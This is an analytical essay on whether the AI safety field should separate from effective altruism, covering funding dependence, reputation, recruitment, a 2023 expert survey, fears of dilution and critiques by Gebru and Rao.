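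Barnes wanted effective altruism to have the same relationship with AI safety as it has with global health. Effective altruists give a lot of money to malaria charities, but the fight against malaria began long before the movement and would continue without it. In reply, one reader estimated that effective altruists spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, when development assistance for health alone came to nearly $70 billion. On those figures, the movement supplied about 0.6 per cent of the money. Another reader pointed out that the total should also include other aid and what poor countries spend on their own development, which would make the movement's share much smaller.

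AI safety's funding is far from this model, since nearly all of the field's philanthropic money in 2025 came from funders linked to effective altruism. An independent safety organisation that falls out with effective altruists may have to close, whereas a malaria charity could look for money elsewhere. The field's research is much closer to the model, because most recent safety papers have no visible link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. "Separation" could mean changing an organisation's name, its recruits or its donors, and a good reason for changing one of these may not justify changing the others.

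### Reasons to separate

AI safety needs many people who will never become effective altruists. In June 2022 Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy advised recruiters to talk more about existential risk and less about effective altruism and longtermism. The fivefold difference in applications at MIT suggests this was good advice for attracting technical students. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a broader base may be the only way for the field to achieve its goals.

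However, people with other motives may choose other work. Motive matters little when improving a test for deception, because the test works or fails whatever its author thinks about the far future, but it matters more when deciding which problem needs a new test. Since most jobs involve carrying out an agenda somebody else chose, a field can benefit from having some effective altruists without recruiting all its staff from them.

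Reputation is a more obvious reason to separate. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of effective altruists leaned left, which is awkward for a safety organisation seeking Republican votes. The association also puts off people who have no sympathy for the Trump administration. In Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'*, a commentator on American politics called the popular versions of these ideas absurd, and said it gave him pause that so many people who fear extinction from AI hold them. He added that this was no reason to conclude that AI is fine, but some readers will conclude that anyway.

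A new name does little to protect an organisation from attacks over its ties to effective altruism. In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation of two non-profits that had supported an open letter calling for slower AI development. Neither has effective altruism in its name, but the newspaper connected both to the movement through their funders and their leaders' old jobs, forum accounts and political donations. To avoid such attacks, an organisation would have to replace its donors and some of its staff, and critics could still point to its history.

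Disowning effective altruism can also do harm. In *The soul of EA is in trouble*, Matt Reardon (2025) accepts that safety organisations needn't advertise where their ideas came from, but thinks some people now disparage the movement. He considers this a mistake, because intelligent outsiders will see that particular views about AI came from effective altruism and will think less of those views too. Most organisations would probably do best to leave effective altruism off their websites and answer honestly when someone asks about it.

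Another argument for separating AI safety from effective altruism is that the people building AI systems may be slower to adopt safety methods they regard as a strange idea from effective altruists. Those methods are useful only if developers adopt them. In one forum discussion, a participant warned that a safety discipline separate from AI development would end up like cybersecurity, in which developers build insecure products and specialists then patch the worst faults.

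This is a strong reason to join machine learning but a weaker one to leave effective altruism, since a researcher can publish at NeurIPS and also attend the movement's conferences. Still, the habits of a close community do make it harder to join the wider field. According to Transformer, the AI professor David Krueger reported in 2023 that safety researchers outside academia gave three main reasons for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write that kind of paper, and they were too busy. Researchers can overcome all three obstacles without leaving effective altruism.

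Some effective altruists wanted separation for the sake of their own movement. William MacAskill worried in 2023 that AI safety would end up "eating EA", leaving less room to ask which problems matter most. He thought this would be a major loss even for people worried about AI, because AI progress might slow down or the case for AI safety might turn out to be wrong in important ways. One of Barnes's readers had asked the organisers of a Boston conference whether it was worth attending for someone interested only in global health. The organisers expected about a tenth of attendees to focus on global health. The reader thought that was enough, but said that half as many would have made the trip doubtful.

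Other readers feared that people would switch to AI for the jobs, without being convinced. In 2026 an effective altruist who doesn't work on AI wrote that people like them got less out of the community than they had in 2022. AI safety and effective altruism also damage each other's reputations. Olvera complains that the public now knows effective altruism, which paid for bed nets, mainly for saying that AI will kill everyone, a view that many members don't hold, including some who work in AI safety.

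Separate student groups would help with this only a little, because ambitious members will still notice if most of the movement's best-paid jobs and largest new grants are in AI.

### Reasons to keep ties

By 2025 MacAskill thought the separation had gone too far. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), he accepts that AI safety has become its own field but says it still benefits from people who think like effective altruists. He thinks the most valuable work often comes from noticing something important that almost nobody is doing. His examples are information security and the control of untrusted AI systems.

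AI control is a good example for his case. Redwood Research specialised in it while the main machine-learning conferences accepted hardly any papers on it. Researchers would probably have taken it up later if they had followed only what was already popular there.

The fullest argument for keeping AI safety tied to effective altruism is *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025) by Arden Koehler, who runs the 80,000 Hours website. She compares the effort to manage advanced AI to a start-up that is still testing products, rather than a factory that only needs more workers and money. People therefore have to keep asking whether their work is helping and be willing to drop it if it isn't. She argues that effective altruism trains them to do this because it starts from a question about how to do good and treats every project as open to revision.

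Koehler considers the objection that safety research now has established agendas. She grants this for a few subjects, such as controlling the supply of AI chips, but points out that some risks, such as the use of AI to seize political power, have only recently received attention. The objection is stronger for technical research than she allows, since hundreds of people there now work on well-defined problems. But the field still may not have found all the problems it should be working on.

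It is harder to show that effective altruists are better at finding them. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replying to Koehler, claimed that they still outperform others "person-for-person", for example in starting useful research agendas. The grantmaker funds the movement's growth and so has a stake in the claim. MacAskill says that many of his examples are too sensitive to publish, so he instead quotes a list of prominent researchers who have posted or commented on the movement's forum. The list's compiler considers them at least close to effective altruism. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose work on AI risk predates the movement.

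Funding also biases the comparison. Donors linked to effective altruism have paid for most independent safety organisations, so people they know and trust have had more chances to start one. A fairer test would compare research agendas that began in the same year with similar budgets. Experts from inside and outside the movement would judge the results five years later, without knowing the founders' names. Without such a test, the claim is plausible but rests mostly on the impressions of people who already believe it.

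Koehler also values the movement's explicit concern with morality. AI companies offer money, status and power, and she thinks people resist these better in a community that admires them for doing the right thing. MacAskill cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who gave up a large part of his family's wealth so that he could speak freely. Koehler herself mentions the obvious counterexample, the fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Two cases are too few to show whether the movement makes people more honest on average.

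Her better argument is about questions that ordinary morality doesn't answer, such as whether AI systems could deserve rights that conflict with human interests. She thinks the professional safety community is poorly prepared for these questions because it focuses on harm to people. This is a good reason for some people to study moral philosophy alongside AI, though an interpretability researcher can do excellent work without it.

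Effective altruists also look for neglected problems, and one of Barnes's readers argued in 2023 that AI safety was no longer neglected, because governments had become interested and the British taskforce was hiring. MacAskill partly agrees. He estimates that a new technical safety researcher at some employers could earn about $1 million a year including shares, so people will fill many of those jobs out of ordinary ambition. He would like effective altruists to take up AI problems with almost no route into them, such as AI welfare and AI-assisted coups, while continuing to work on safety, global health and animal welfare. His plan resembles Barnes's, except that the movement would keep working on AI.

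The main practical reason to keep ties is money. Companies have weak incentives to pay for some kinds of safety research, and governments have so far paid for little outside their own institutes. Dependence on one funder is a weakness, but cutting off that funder before finding others would close many of the organisations that critics want to make independent. Grantees don't have to share the funder's philosophy, so the field can recruit without reference to effective altruism now, but it will need the movement's donors until it finds new ones.

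### What safety experts said in 2023

In 2023, the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum surveyed AI safety experts on many of these questions. Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, invited 54 people from organisations including OpenAI, DeepMind, Redwood Research and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. Most agreed that organisations with effective altruist branding should drop it if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Most of those who answered another question thought that engaging with effective altruism generally improved people's safety work.

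These opinions are compatible, because effective altruism's ideas can help researchers even when its name puts off officials. Respondents who saw a benefit mentioned careful reasoning, taking risks seriously and sensible priorities. Others mentioned drawbacks, including looking like a cult and tending to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work. A majority wanted separate safety and effective altruism groups at the top 20 universities, but respondents were unsure about the top 100.

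They disagreed much more about resources. The survey asked them to assume that 30 per cent of the movement's people and money went to AI safety, and to say what the share should be over the next year or two. Answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 100 per cent.

The sample makes these findings hard to apply to the whole field. Justen and colleagues describe the results as the views of experts whom experienced staff at their centre knew well. They note that they were less likely to know people who thought the movement made safety work worse. People who disliked effective altruism also had less reason to answer its survey. Only 14 people answered the question about quality, so a majority could be as few as eight people, or 15 per cent of those invited.

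The same bias makes the result about branding more persuasive, because respondents friendly to effective altruism should, if anything, have been reluctant to tell organisations to drop the name. But the sample was small and dates from the year after FTX collapsed, when the name was unusually unpopular, and respondents gave quick answers about the next year or two.

### The fear of dilution

Some people who care most about catastrophic risk worry that AI safety will gain respectability by turning to other problems. Reardon worries that organisations take on modest, uncontroversial questions to gain influence, planning to use it later to prevent extinction, and then forget that original purpose. He criticises a summary of AI risks that BlueDot used in its course because it covered discrimination, copyright and faulty self-driving cars before the dangers he considers most serious. He says he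 has more than once met graduates of the course who seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk.

One reader described three ways this could happen. An organisation might keep gathering influence and never decide it was time to use it. It might hire well-connected people with other priorities, and so drive away the staff most worried about extinction. Or its staff might want status, which they would earn among effective altruists by reducing existential risk but in Washington by working on whatever is in the news. The reader guessed that this third cause was the most common.

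Reardon's evidence is anecdotal, and he says the field has not reached a crisis. A course that begins with copyright may also keep students who would have left one that began with extinction. BlueDot could test this by randomly assigning applicants to one of the two versions and comparing what they are working on two years later.

There is better evidence that companies influence the choice of research, though it comes from few people. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. Researchers became reluctant to start projects that they might not get permission to publish. Another account in the same article, also from a former OpenAI researcher, was that claims about the benefits of AI faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

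The conference papers are harder to interpret. Work in the largest subfields also helps companies build better products, but papers on deception and dangerous capabilities have multiplied too. Suppose a field grows from 50 papers, 25 of them about catastrophe, to 1,000 papers, 100 of them about catastrophe. The field is more diluted, because the share about catastrophe has fallen from half to a tenth, but it produces four times as many papers on the subject.

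Dilution is damaging when someone who would have worked on catastrophic risk does something easier to publish instead. Counting papers can't detect this. A researcher would need to follow the same people and organisations over time, compare the projects they proposed with those they finished, and ask why they dropped the rest. If people who moved from non-profits to companies gave up work on catastrophic risk much more often than similar people who stayed, the worry would be justified.

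Dan Hendrycks has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms, "misguided", and blames the views of grantmakers and Anthropic's leaders. If he is right, donors as well as companies can make a subject too popular, so independence from companies would not be enough to protect the field from fashion.

### The fear that old assumptions remain

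Other critics think effective altruism has influenced AI safety too much and will continue to influence it as the field grows. In Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, Timnit Gebru (2022) argues that rich donors have shaped AI research around preventing an imagined apocalypse and building a beneficial AGI. Gebru is a computer scientist who says Google fired her over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She thinks the pursuit of "safe" AGI set off a race to build ever larger models, which spread hateful text and disinformation and harm marginalised people most. As an alternative, she offers Te Hiku Media, which builds technology for the Māori language under a licence meant to benefit Māori first.

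Her claim about the race has some support. OpenAI and Anthropic both began with talk of safety and now build some of the world's most capable models. Gebru says most of the $704 million Anthropic raised in 2021 came from effective altruist billionaires. Some effective altruists also worry that their own efforts have sped up AI development.

Her case is weaker on OpenAI. She cites the $1 billion that Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and others committed to it, and notes that Musk and Thiel had spoken at effective altruism conferences. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant is a much clearer link to the movement than those talks, but it equals only 3 per cent of that sum. Google was also developing large language models for its own reasons, so the race might well have happened without effective altruism.

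Gebru's broader claim is that "research priorities follow the funding". It would be supported if researchers who won grants changed subject more often than similar applicants who narrowly missed out. Her criticism would be stronger if the new safety work had come at the expense of research on present harms than if both had grown. In a later discussion with the writer Émile Torres, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru said that her main interest in their joint work was the connection between the AGI movement and eugenics. That claim is about where ideas came from, and showing what today's researchers believe would require separate evidence.

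Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends in the rationalist community, criticises how people reason in what he calls the "EA formation", made up of effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. In *EA Safety* (Rao, 2026), he says he thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty within a model, such as lowering a probability from 80 to 60 per cent, but bad at doubting the model itself. He says they rarely ask whether people from another culture or discipline might see something that their own way of counting value can't represent. He considers this dangerous in people who also feel a strong duty to act on their conclusions and now have the money and influence to do so.

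Rao's definition makes his theory difficult to test. Someone belongs to the formation if its ideas have shaped how they act, whether or not they call themselves an effective altruist, so nobody can leave just by changing jobs or dropping the label. That is reasonable for a theory about influence, but he needs a way to distinguish people the formation influenced from people who reached similar conclusions independently. Field's survey suggests that the second group is large, since many of the experts shared the concern without knowing the older community's ideas.

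His charge of "low-empiricism" also applies less to safety research than it once did, because much of that research is now experimental. But researchers' assumptions still affect how they interpret the results. Transformer describes a paper that compares studies of AI "scheming" with early attempts to teach language to apes, in which researchers overestimated the apes' abilities. According to the paper, a small, close-knit group writes most of the scheming studies and may be inclined to find what it fears. Replications by researchers with no stake in the conclusion would show how much this inclination affects the findings.

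A survey could test both Rao's theory and the dilution worry. It would ask new safety researchers which harms matter most, what evidence would change their minds and how they would divide a budget, then repeat the questions three years later. If newcomers moved towards the older members' answers, and similar researchers outside the field didn't, Rao would have good evidence that the assumptions spread. If the older members moved towards the newcomers' answers, Reardon would have more reason to worry. The survey should include grantmakers too, because researchers' views could change while grantmakers' views stayed the same.
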